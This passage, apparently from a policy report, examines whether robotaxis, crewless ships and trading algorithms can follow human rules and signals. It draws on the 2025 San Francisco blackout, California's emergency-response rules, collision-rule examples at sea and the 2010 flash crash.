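But the failures should then become rarer, and the record so far doesn't suggest that experience has solved the problem. Waymo's cars entered closures 13 times in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and about 11 times in roughly the six weeks after 1 October, when every car already had the software meant to prevent it. The comparison is rough, because there were so few separate clusters and the cars may have passed many more closures in the autumn.

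The school bus failures, and perhaps some of the Bay Area entries, were errors of judgement in which the car had the relevant rules but ranked them wrongly. Traffic law and custom don't rank every rule, and people fill the gaps by thinking about what each rule is for. A driver who knows that the stop arm protects children doesn't need to be told that it outranks courtesy to buses. Engineers can add that instruction, as Waymo did, but it may not help with the next conflict, such as a fire engine coming up behind a car that is waiting for a school bus.

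Errors of this kind make the conformity view more demanding without refuting it. A carmaker has to teach its cars the rules and their purposes, and check after every update that the cars still apply both.

The traffic break is only weak evidence that agents need a new protocol. The police had no contact with Waymo, but they had no radio link to the human drivers either, and those drivers stayed behind the patrol cars. Hogan did so without ever having seen a traffic break before. The signal was good enough for anyone who could guess why a police car would swerve across a freeway. Either a message to Waymo or better judgement could have stopped the Waymo car.

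The ambulance in Austin and the officer's detour are better evidence. Even a car that understood every gesture couldn't ask a question, explain why it was stuck or agree to reverse two metres and try again. Human drivers do all of this through an open window. The customs of the road depend on every vehicle having somebody in it who can talk, and a car can't make up for the missing conversation by copying how that person drives.

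Waymo's remedies also go beyond reading signals better. Along with the June software, it introduced ways to identify planned closures in advance. It also expanded remote assistance, in which staff help a car from a distance, for cars that enter a construction zone. Human drivers usually need neither, because they can see the cones. If Waymo's cars still depend on advance notice and remote staff after several more rounds of corrections, following people's existing signals will have proved not to be enough, even for one of the most common signals on the road.

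## Do direct channels between emergency services and driverless fleets work?

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo cars stopped at junctions to wait for the company's remote staff, while the city's emergency dispatchers waited on hold to get stopped cars moved. Waymo and the city later gave separate accounts of the day to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in the state.

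### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also asks remote assistance staff to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for an answer. Waymo (2026) said in its filing that these requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 pm. Replies slowed, and some cars sat at dark junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 pm.

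Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a stoppage, in which a car can't proceed without outside help. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, so at most about 64 ended with somebody retrieving the car.

Waymo's cars in the area made about 1,500 stops, an average of about two per car. Some accounts confuse stops with cars. Senator Dave Cortese's press release *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, for example, reports that about 1,500 vehicles stalled, nearly twice as many as Waymo had in the area.

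Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* adds that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Dividing the stops by the crossings would give a misleading failure rate, because the stops include waits in traffic jams and behind other stationary vehicles. But if the company's count is right, the cars could generally apply the rule for dark signals.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with the police, fire and emergency departments, gives the city's account. It lists 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stopped Waymos blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. The city thinks the true numbers were higher, because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports.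 Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand, but the city's records show at least four.

Waymo had suspended rides by the time most of the reports came in, between 6 and 8 pm, but refusing new passengers doesn't move a car that is already stuck.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose ten remote staff are available to answer requests from cars at San Francisco's dark traffic signals, and each request takes one of them a minute. If eight requests arrive each minute, the staff keep up, apart from short waits when several come together. If the outage spreads and 14 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by four every minute. After 55 minutes, 220 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait 22 minutes for an answer.

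The only real figure is the 55 minutes between the surge at about 5 pm and the suspension of rides. The number of staff, the handling time and the request rates are assumptions. A real backlog would grow more slowly after a while, because a waiting car can't reach another dark junction and send another request.

Four extra staff would stop this backlog from growing, but clearing it in 20 minutes would take 15 extra. The company could instead have the cars send requests half as often, and the original ten people would then clear the backlog in about 73 minutes. If the cars had asked half as often from the start, no backlog would have formed.

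Waymo's repairs are mostly of this kind. It can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there request confirmation less often. An alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages. A pilot would probably not have exposed the problem, because with a tenth as many cars, the example produces 1.4 requests a minute, which two people could handle.

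KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43. If 70 was the total across all shifts, far fewer would have been on duty at any moment. Either number could be enough on an ordinary day, when cars in different cities need help at different times, but a blackout causes hundreds of cars to need help from the same few operators at once.

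The blackout suggests that agents need more than people's existing rules. The cars had the right rule for a dark signal, but many of them paused at once to get permission from the same office. A single car doing this would have been harmless. Human drivers also slow down at dark junctions, but they decide for themselves when to go.

### Dispatchers on hold

Between about 3 and 8 pm, the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, an average of about five minutes each, and SFMTA says the callers spent a large majority of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo told a hearing in March 2026 that the surge in requests from its cars, which had left the cars stuck, also slowed its answers to the hotline.

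At 5:32 pm dispatchers sent firefighters to a fire near Grant Avenue and messaged driverless car companies to avoid the area. They repeated the message at 5:37. A Waymo still blocked one of the fire units. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold at 5:53.

Quicker answers would have helped there, but they might not have done much for an ambulance that left at 5:14 for a call near 7th Street and met a disabled Waymo on the way. Somebody had to come and move the car, as in the Austin case where a Waymo blocked an ambulance. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 to ask Waymo to move it, and called again at 5:55 to ask when its field team would arrive. The ambulance was 40 minutes late.

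A shortage of remote staff doesn't explain every case either. At 2:20 pm, more than two hours before the surge in requests, firefighters reached the burning substation that had caused the outage and found a Waymo blocking traffic, which they had to move to let other crews in.

The hotline had already failed during an emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. The mayor stepped in again in December. Relying on the mayor may work for a city with one large fleet, but San Francisco expects several more companies.

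### California's protocol since July 2026

A 2024 state law and the regulations that followed it in April 2026 turned these informal arrangements into duties. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) and the California State Assembly's hearing paper describe a procedure that works roughly as follows:

1. An emergency official calls the company's dedicated line. Staff who know the car's situation must answer within 30 seconds, at any hour when the car is on a public road.
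2. An official near the car can use its two-way voice link instead, with the same time limit.
3. The remote staff must follow the official's instructions. They must be able to immobilise the car or bring it to a controlled stop, and to help the official use the manual override if the car has one.
4. To clear a whole area, local emergency officials send the company a geofencing message, which marks the area as closed. The company has two minutes to direct its cars out, and no others may enter.
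5. If a car breaks a traffic law, a police officer can issue the company a notice of noncompliance. The company must give the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marked the driving as dangerous.

The hotline and voice link became compulsory on 1 July 2026. The Assembly's paper dates the notices from 1 January.

If Waymo had met the 30-second limit during the blackout, callers would have waited at most 15 and a half minutes in total across the 31 calls. But the limit covers only how quickly somebody picks up. Under the regulations, remote drivers control a car in real time, while remote assistants can only advise it or give it a new goal. Companies don't have to have remote drivers, so a police officer who gets through in ten seconds may reach somebody who can suggest a way out to the car but can't steer it.

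The two-minute geofencing deadline has a similar gap, because a company can meet it by sending the order to leave, even if its cars are boxed in by traffic and can't leave.

The notices are the weakest part. An officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers, and the police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV relies on companies to report the notices they receive. The notices also carry no set penalty, so they are a much weaker threat than the DMV's power to restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars enter a closed area.

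Even a perfect hotline would be too slow for some police work. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers nearly 900 metres in 30 seconds. The police didn't use the hotline during the traffic break on Interstate 280, although it had been compulsory for four months. For a manoeuvre that lasts a few minutes, either the car has to recognise the signal itself or the police have to warn the company in advance.

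### The Fourth of July gridlock

Three days after the hotline rule took effect, more than 100,000 people came to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. More than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026). Some ran out of charge while idling and needed a tow. In a letter quoted in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026), Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that by the end of the show, other driverless cars had stopped in traffic lanes and trapped transit shuttles.

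We can't tell whether the new protocol failed its first test, because it is unclear whether the city ever sent a geofencing message. There is no mention of one in Waymo's statements or in press reports of Lurie's letter. If the city sent one early and the cars stayed, the two-minute rule failed. If it sent one after the streets had filled, the cars had no way to comply. If nobody sent one, the rule wasn't tested, though the omission would suggest that officials weren't ready to use it.

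It is also unclear how much of the gridlock Waymo caused. The company declined to say how many of its cars had trouble. It blamed unplanned road closures for part of the congestion and said it had worked closely with the city's emergency operations centre, according to Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I’m home*. A city transport official said the system couldn't handle so many people. One bus passenger told KQED that her bus had moved less than a block in 45 minutes, among human drivers who were breaking traffic rules to get ahead.

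The evidence on manual overrides is more worrying, although it is second-hand. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes Lurie as writing that, according to reports, the overrides "did not work as designed". San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct a car with hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone, and use the override to drive the car away themselves only if remote staff can't move it. If the override doesn't work either, they have to push the car, tow it or go round it.

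In October the city barred Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, from a large area along the northern waterfront during Fleet Week, a naval festival with an air show. KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* (2026) reports that this was the first such restriction for Fleet Week, though the city had used them for other big events, and that officials based it on lessons from 4 July. Closing an area in advance avoids having to get cars out of a jam. But it also takes away a service that some people need, and it doesn't help in a blackout, which the city can't foresee.

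### Signals from cars to people

The hotline, the voice link and the geofencing message are all for officials, so other people who come across a stuck driverless car have nobody to ask. Gazetteer SF quotes a man who spent two hours in the 4 July jam and said that drivers got out and yelled at the empty Waymos.

A display on the outside of the car could show people whose way is blocked that it is waiting for help and how long the help will take, so that they could decide whether to turn round. A marker lamp that lights up when a car is driving itself could save an officer from looking for a driver. California already requires each company's plan for first responders to explain how to recognise its cars and how to tell whether one is in autonomous mode. But an officer in an emergency would find it easier to look for a lamp than to remember each company's plan.

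A display that gives people instructions is riskier. A pedestrian who sees "safe to cross" on one car may step into the next lane, where a human driver hasn't stopped. Colours and symbols also need agreed meanings. A green light on a car could mean that the car is about to go or that the pedestrian may go. As in the narrow-road game, either meaning would work if every maker chose the same one, and makers could agree on one easily while few cars have such lights.

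Marker lamps could also make the crossing game worse by showing pedestrians which cars are sure to yield. A lamp that lights only when the car has stopped and needs help could be a compromise, because it would alert officers and other drivers without showing every pedestrian that the car will yield. The difference would be small for Waymo, because the sensors on its cars already make them easy to recognise.

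### State and federal bills

The 2026 regulations didn't require companies to send anyone to the scene. Conklin (2026) complained about this in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* on behalf of an association of California cities, which supported Senate Bill 1246. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026. From July 2028, companies must send a local technician when emergency officials ask for one and let officials have a car shut down or moved remotely, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). They must also tell cities when an outage affects their cars and report their response times to the state every quarter.

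A company can be fined up to $10,000 per vehicle if its car blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes after officials ask for a technician. If the city's 5:28 call on the night of the blackout had counted as such a request, the 30 minutes would have ended at 5:58, so the car that delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes might not have led to that fine.

The fines may also be too small to make hiring many technicians worthwhile. If keeping one on call around the clock costs $60 an hour, that comes to about $526,000 a year, or as much as 52 of the largest fines. Other violations carry fines of up to $5,000, and cities can take companies to court, which may matter more. The quarterly reports could be the most useful part of the law, because they should show whether companies are meeting the 30-second limit.

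The law does less about the backlog of requests. According to CalMatters, one version of the bill would have required companies to have enough communications capacity for their peak number of simultaneous remote sessions. SFCTA's list of the law's main duties omits this requirement, so it may have been dropped. Even if it remains, "capacity" could mean data links rather than staff, and adding links without staff would only let more cars wait. The law also requires remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a US licence. City supervisors had objected to Waymo's use of operators in the Philippines, but if those operators only advise the cars rather than drive them, the rule may not cover them.

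Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) objected that the bill added rigid rules and would restart a process that had already taken two years. Legislators were indeed writing a second set of rules before anyone had tried the first. But the blackout had already made it obvious that somebody needs to move stuck cars, and the 2028 start date leaves time to learn from the first set.

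The federal bill is closer to California's existing protocol than to the new law. According to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026), the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which Representative Kevin Mullin announced in July 2026, would require companies to run a 24-hour hotline and give emergency crews response plans, and would create a process for closing areas to driverless cars. The federal road safety regulator would write national emergency standards. Waymo said it supported efforts to standardize how companies deal with first responders.

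The bill as announced included no extra money for public safety agencies, even though their staff would need training, and Mullin acknowledged this as an obstacle. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders. But without a common procedure, every new company gives police officers and firefighters another set of instructions to learn.

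## Can crewless vessels follow the collision rules at sea?

Having agents follow people's existing rules is more likely to work at sea than on the road. Driving customs differ from city to city, but one treaty, the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs), has set the rules for the high seas since 1977. A crewless vessel that could apply them would need little local knowledge on the open ocean.

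### Rules written for someone on the bridge

Some of the rules are precise enough to program. According to NOAA's *International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules*, a US government edition, a ship is overtaking another if it approaches from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam, the line straight out from the other ship's side. Two ships under engine power that meet head-on must each turn to starboard (right), so that each passes on the other's port (left) side. Turning left would work just as well if every ship did it, as on the narrow road.

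Many of the collision rules depend on judgement. Every vessel must keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing" at all times. A crew in any doubt about whether there is a risk of collision must assume there is. To avoid a collision, a crew should act "in ample time" and make a change large enough for the other crew to notice by eye or on radar, so one large turn is better than several small ones. A crew that follows the specific rules can still be at fault for neglecting a precaution that "the ordinary practice of seamen" requires. A crew may also depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger.

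Duties also depend on what the other vessel is doing. A ship under engine power must usually keep clear of a vessel that is sailing, fishing with nets, unable to manoeuvre or doing work that limits how it can move. Crews signal most of these conditions with lights and shapes, which software would have to recognise. In fog, when neither ship can see the other, neither has priority and both must act to avoid a collision.

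A computer has some advantages over a human crew, since it can track dozens of radar contacts without getting tired. People also often break the collision rules, known as the COLREGs. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which violations of these rules were the largest contributing factor.

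### A crossing at 12 knots

Ship A is heading north and ship B is heading west, both under engine power at 12 knots in clear weather. Each is four nautical miles from the point where their paths cross, so they will collide in 20 minutes. From A's bridge, B stays 45 degrees to the right of the bow and slowly grows larger. A steady compass bearing like this is the standard sign of a collision risk.

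A has B on its starboard side, so A must keep out of the way. It must act early and substantially, and avoid crossing ahead of B if it can. B must hold its course and speed, which lets A plan around it. The obvious move for A is to turn right and pass behind B. If A turns instantly and then holds its new course, the closest the ships come to each other is as follows:

| Minutes left when A turns | 30° turn, nautical miles | 60° turn, nautical miles |
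|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The rules require A to pass at a "safe distance" but give no figure. If A's programmer chooses one mile, A must make a 30-degree turn with about 14 minutes left, or a 60-degree turn with seven. If the programmer chooses half a mile, a 60-degree turn with three and a half minutes left is enough. The minimum time that counts as "ample" varies fourfold with the numbers the programmer has to supply. A human officer also has to supply these numbers, but adjusts them to the weather, the size of the ships and how the other ship is behaving.

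B's position is harder, because its duty changes during the encounter. B may manoeuvre as soon as it "becomes apparent" that A is not taking appropriate action. It must manoeuvre once the ships are so close that A alone can't prevent the collision. If A needs three minutes to turn clear, B must act from three minutes before the collision, when the ships are about 0.85 miles apart. But B has to estimate A's turning ability from what it can observe, and the rules don't specify how many minutes of inaction make a failure apparent.

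Two programs that both follow the rules can therefore get in each other's way. If A's software always turns with seven minutes left and B's stops waiting with eight left, B will change course in every such encounter just before A would have acted. If B turned 45 degrees to port and A then turned 45 degrees to starboard, they would be heading almost straight at each other. To prevent this, the rules say B must not turn to port for a ship on its port side, if circumstances allow. When both turn to starboard, the turns reinforce each other. With ten minutes left, a 30-degree turn by each ship doubles the gap from 0.7 to 1.4 miles.

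Researchers have to choose the missing numbers themselves. *Staying on Spec* (2026) treats another ship as head-on if it approaches from within 10 degrees of the bow on either side. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) allows the ship that must give way a fixed time to manoeuvre and twice that time to end the risk of collision. A slightly different angle would usually do little harm, because turning right is normally correct both in a head-on meeting and in a crossing where the ship must give way. Different time limits matter more, as the example shows, and a shared standard could set common limits without changing the treaty. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), a review from November, still lists turning the rules into algorithms as a challenge.

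### A third ship

Now add ship C, which is heading south towards the same point, also four miles away and also at 12 knots.

| Pair | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| A and B | A gives way, B holds its course |
| B and C | B gives way, C holds its course |
| A and C | Both turn right |

B must hold its course for A and give way to C. C must hold its course for B and turn right for A. Only A can satisfy all its duties at once, by turning right. *Staying on Spec* points out that the COLREGs always define encounters as being between two vessels. They allow vessels to depart from the rules in immediate danger, which is hard to claim with 20 minutes left.

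The three ships can avoid each other by all turning right, which takes them round the crossing point like cars on a roundabout. If they each turn 30 degrees with ten minutes left, no two of them come closer than 1.4 miles. But B and C would each be breaking a duty to hold course, and neither knows whether the others have thought of the same solution. Crews can settle this with a short conversation over VHF, the voice radio that ships use to call each other. A program that checks one pair of ships at a time could keep switching between holding course and turning, making the series of small changes that the rules discourage.

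### Tests with simulated and model boats

In *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways*, Trevisan, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested software for small autonomous boats on maps of Amsterdam's canals. Ten times a second, each boat's planner simulates at least 1,000 sequences of movements over the next ten seconds for its own boat and the boats around it. The planner scores each combination and blends the best ones, and the boat carries out the first step of its own part.

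The planner penalizes breaches of navigation rules but does not forbid them. In the simulations, a collision carried a penalty of 2,000 and a rule breach a penalty of 100, so a boat could break a rule if it had no other way to make progress. The team included two rules from the COLREGs, which require a boat to turn right when it meets another head-on and to give way to a boat crossing from the right.

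Trevisan and colleagues report 780 simulated runs without a collision or a deadlock, but in two thirds of them a single computer steered every boat or the boats told each other where they were heading. The other 260 runs, in which the boats did not communicate, are the closest to meeting an unfamiliar vessel. The table compares these 260 with runs where each boat assumed the others would keep going straight.

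| Test | Plans for all boats: runs completed | Rule violations | Assumes others go straight: runs completed | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two boats, head-on | 100 of 100 | 0 | 92 of 100 | 48 |
| Two boats, crossing | 100 of 100 | 0 | 98 of 100 | 11 |
| Four boats | 60 of 60 | 3 | 42 of 60 | 112 |

The collision rules require only the boat with priority to go straight in a crossing, and neither boat should go straight in a head-on meeting. When each boat assumed the other would go straight, both swerved left in a quarter of the head-on runs. In most of the crossings, the boat with priority slowed down and the other went ahead of it, contrary to the rules.

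Yet the software counted only 11 violations in those crossings. It judged compliance from the boats' relative positions and speeds, and checked only boats within six metres, so it probably missed wrong-way crossings at greater distances. A score of zero means only that the planner avoided close breaches of two rules, and good seamanship requires much more than that.

An earlier planner did much worse, finishing only 52 of 100 head-on runs and 74 of 100 crossings. Most of its failures were deadlocks. It treated the rules as a force pushing the boats apart, which could leave both boats stuck in a narrow canal. These deadlocks involved only two cautious boats, while the jams on San Francisco's streets involved dozens of cars.

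The team also tested two small prototypes outdoors, and the boats completed 20 head-on and crossing encounters without colliding or breaking a rule. Their top speed was 0.3 metres per second, slower than walking pace. Even a true failure rate of 14% would produce no failures in 20 attempts about 5% of the time.

No human-crewed vessel took part in the simulations or the outdoor tests. The planner is designed on the assumption that every boat minimises the same cost function, which was true in these tests because the boats ran the same software. A tourist in a hired canal boat would be an unfamiliar partner, like the separately trained partners in the Hanabi experiments. The tests also left out the hardest part of the crossing example, where a ship has to hold its course and then decide whether the other ship has waited too long to give way.

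### The 2026 code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous and remotely operated ships. The code took effect on 1 July and is voluntary for now (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more (U.S. Coast Guard, *Adoption of the International Code*, 2026). It can also apply to a ship with people on board if a machine or someone ashore performs functions such as navigation (DNV, *IMO MSC 111*, 2026).

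The code mostly sets goals and leaves the methods to designers. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026), based on a February draft, reports that a ship's navigation system must "continuously monitor all information necessary for safe navigation". The draft also adopts the COLREGs by reference, which fits the conformity view's prediction that an international code could leave the collision rules unchanged. This is good evidence of what governments prefer, but it doesn't show that ships can comply. The draft also doesn't supply the numbers missing from the COLREGs, so two approved ships could still use different cutoffs for "ample time".

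The draft had no specific standard for understanding sounds or VHF calls, which most autonomous navigation systems can't yet do, according to The Maritime Executive. A crewless ship must still keep a lookout by hearing, but the code sets no test of whether it can. In the crossing example, A's officer might radio B to say she will pass behind it in five minutes. If B can't understand her, it may turn because it assumes she is doing nothing.

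Communication between vessels matters even more on inland waters. In narrow channels on the Great Lakes and some American rivers, a vessel heading downstream with the current has priority over one heading upstream. The downstream vessel must propose how and where the two will pass, and start the exchange of signals. A crewless vessel that can't take part in this exchange can't fully follow the US inland rules.

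Under the code, a human master, who may be ashore, remains responsible for the ship and must be able to intervene. This makes it clear who has the final say, unlike the pilots' guide in the Überlingen collision. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, finds a contradiction in an advanced draft, which defines an autonomous ship as one that operates without human assistance and then requires human oversight. The two are compatible if the ship steers itself and a person can overrule it. But Friedman also notes that the draft leaves unclear whether a remote control centre must be staffed.

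Remote supervision should work better for large ships than for cars. In the crossing example, a master ashore has up to 20 minutes to notice the problem, whereas a car on a freeway travels hundreds of metres in the time it takes someone to answer a phone. The advantage shrinks if one person is watching several ships over a slow or broken connection. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* describes this as a particular difficulty of crewless ships.

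IMO plans to gather experience with the voluntary code, start developing a mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. DNV, which certifies ships, says that 2032 is the earliest date and that the timetable may need to be reviewed. It adds that IMO could adopt the mandatory code before it finishes gathering data, in which case the binding rules might be based on less experience than planned.

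The same IMO meeting also took a step towards machine-readable communication between ships. Many vessels already broadcast their identity and position through the automatic identification system (AIS). From 2028 ships may instead carry a newer system that can exchange more data and check who sent it. A crewless ship could perhaps use it to announce its intended route. However, carrying the system will be voluntary, and a small boat without it would not receive the announcement.

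### Collisions so far

On the evening of 10 August 2024, a 45-foot motorboat travelling at about 20 knots hit an uncrewed research boat on Lake Erie. The collision threw the motorboat's operator to the deck, causing minor injuries. The research boat, worth about $186,000, was a total loss. It had little autonomy, although NOAA (2024), the US ocean agency that ran it, logged it as an autonomous vehicle. It was set to return to preset points whenever it drifted more than 150 feet from them, and it could not assess the traffic around it.

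The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* (2026) reports that a remote pilot was supposed to be monitoring the crewless boat from home, and that its navigation cameras were switched off. The boat had no horn or other audible warning, and its hull rose one foot above the water in three-foot waves. At 20 knots, someone who spotted it 200 metres away would have had 19 seconds to react. The motorboat's radar and AIS were off, which is legal for a boat of that size.

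US accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the research boat effectively had no proper lookout (Schuler, 2026, *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*). They found no industry-wide standards for how visible such boats should be or how they should avoid collisions, and urged the Coast Guard to write some. Because the boat failed at the first duty in the rules, keeping a lookout, the accident is not evidence of how well an algorithm interprets the later ones.

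A collision off the English coast on 19 September 2025 may be more informative. The Iceni Legend, a 22-metre vessel carrying six people to a wind turbine, hit X18, an uncrewed survey boat less than five metres long, in clear weather. Nobody was hurt, but X18 sank. *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026), from Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch, doesn't give a cause yet. The damage was to the Iceni Legend's port bow and X18's starboard side, which would fit a crossing in which X18 had to give way. But the damage can't show which rule applied, because if survey work restricted X18's movements, the Iceni Legend, as an ordinary motor vessel, would have had to give way instead.

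In July 2025 two uncrewed boats collided during a US Navy test off California. One stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software fault, the other hit its side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water, Reuters reported that August. Weeks earlier, in another test, an autonomous boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. He was rescued. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the separate software that controlled them. The Pentagon later paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of that software.

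Under the COLREGs, a vessel that can't manoeuvre because of an exceptional circumstance has priority over one that can. The moving boat therefore had to avoid the stalled one whatever the angle of approach, and applying the rule required no subtle interpretation.

The accidents so far have involved small craft. The 2026 international code is for large cargo ships and would not have applied to any of these boats, because the research and survey boats were far too small and the code excludes warships.

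### Why a short list of accidents proves little

These few accidents can't be used to estimate a collision rate, because there are few crewless vessels and nobody publishes how often they meet other traffic. GAO, the US government's audit office, describes the use of autonomous ships as not widespread. Even the authorities don't always know where crewless vessels are. In July 2026 the US Coast Guard reported several operations near major West Coast ports that had not been coordinated with the local port authorities in advance (Marine Technology News' *Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned Vessels* (2026)).

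The Coast Guard's own trial on the Great Lakes shows how light the traffic can be. From April to November 2026, it ran six uncrewed 33-foot vessels, powered by wind and sun, to collect weather data and help its crews spot emergencies. MarineLink's *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation* (2026) puts the area of the lakes at 94,000 square miles, more than 15,000 for each vessel. Most motor vessels have to keep clear of such a vessel when it is sailing without an engine, so a safe meeting may result more from the other crew's actions than from the drone's.

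If each of the six vessels had 50 close encounters in a season, and one encounter in 1,000 ended in a collision, the trial would still have a 74% chance of a season without a collision. At the same rates, a fleet 100 times as large would average about 30 collisions a season. Like other small pilots, the trial would provide even less evidence about collisions between two crewless vessels, such as the collision off California.

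A more useful trial would send crewless vessels through hundreds of planned encounters with human crews, some of whom would deliberately fail to give way. It would record when the crewless vessel stopped waiting for the other ship to give way and which way it turned. The IMO's data-gathering phase could collect similar evidence from working ships if it records safe encounters as well as accidents.

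## What happened when trading algorithms mostly met each other

Trading programs have dealt with each other in huge numbers for well over a decade, so financial markets offer the longest record of how agents behave after wide deployment. Most of the programs in the early incidents followed fixed rules, and programs that learn have since joined them.

An exchange's order book lists the offers to buy and sell waiting at each price. Suppose the best offer to buy a share is 500 at $39.99 and the best offer to sell is 500 at $40.01. Somebody who wants to sell 500 shares right away gets $39.99 each, but somebody who wants to sell 2,000 has to accept lower prices for the other 1,500. A market maker offers both to buy and to sell, earns the two-cent gap, and tries not to hold much stock for long. Most market makers are free to stop trading if prices start moving fast.

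The order book is already a complete protocol. Everyone uses the same messages to place, change and cancel orders, and the exchange matches the best-priced orders first, starting with the earliest when prices are equal. The programs in the 2010 crash interpreted each other's messages correctly.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 pm in New York, a mutual fund company later identified as Waddell & Reed started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the number traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time", according to the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, done partly by hand, had taken more than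 five hours, according to the regulators' report, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote in *The Flash Crash* (2010).

The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts, which had made up 34% of trading over the previous three days. They rarely held more than 4,000 contracts between them, so they couldn't absorb a sale of 75,000 and soon began selling too. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts, 49% of the total, but added only about 200 to their holdings, so they were mostly passing the same contracts around. If trading partners were random, both sides of a trade would have been high-frequency traders about 12% of the time on the earlier days and 24% in those 14 seconds.

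This trading sped up the sale. If 20,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume sells 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 60,000 a minute, the program sells 5,400, although no additional investor wants to buy. Each time a contract it has sold changes hands, the program's sales in the next minute rise by 0.09 contracts. If those contracts change hands more than about 11 times a minute (1 ÷ 0.09), the program's own selling is enough to keep its sales accelerating. The programmer had presumably assumed that high volume meant plenty of buyers, which is usually right.

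By 2:45:28 the offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the morning's level. Duffy (2010), who chaired the exchange's parent company, CME, told the US Senate that sales of just 1,100 contracts had pushed the price down 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second. The exchange's computers then paused trading for five seconds. Traders could enter and cancel orders during the pause, but no order could be filled. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and began to rise. The E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes, and it gained 6.4% over the next 23.

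Individual shares were still falling. Many market makers had withdrawn, leaving only placeholder offers that nobody had expected to use. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in about three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. Between 2:40 and 3:00 pm, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

### Disputes over the cause

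Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders didn't start the crash but made it worse. On ordinary days these traders bought as prices rose, sold as they fell, and reversed the trades 10 to 20 seconds later. Their behaviour during the crash on 6 May was statistically almost the same. It had done little harm the day before, so a test of any one program on that day's data would probably have found nothing wrong. The finding is hard for others to check because it relies on confidential account records.

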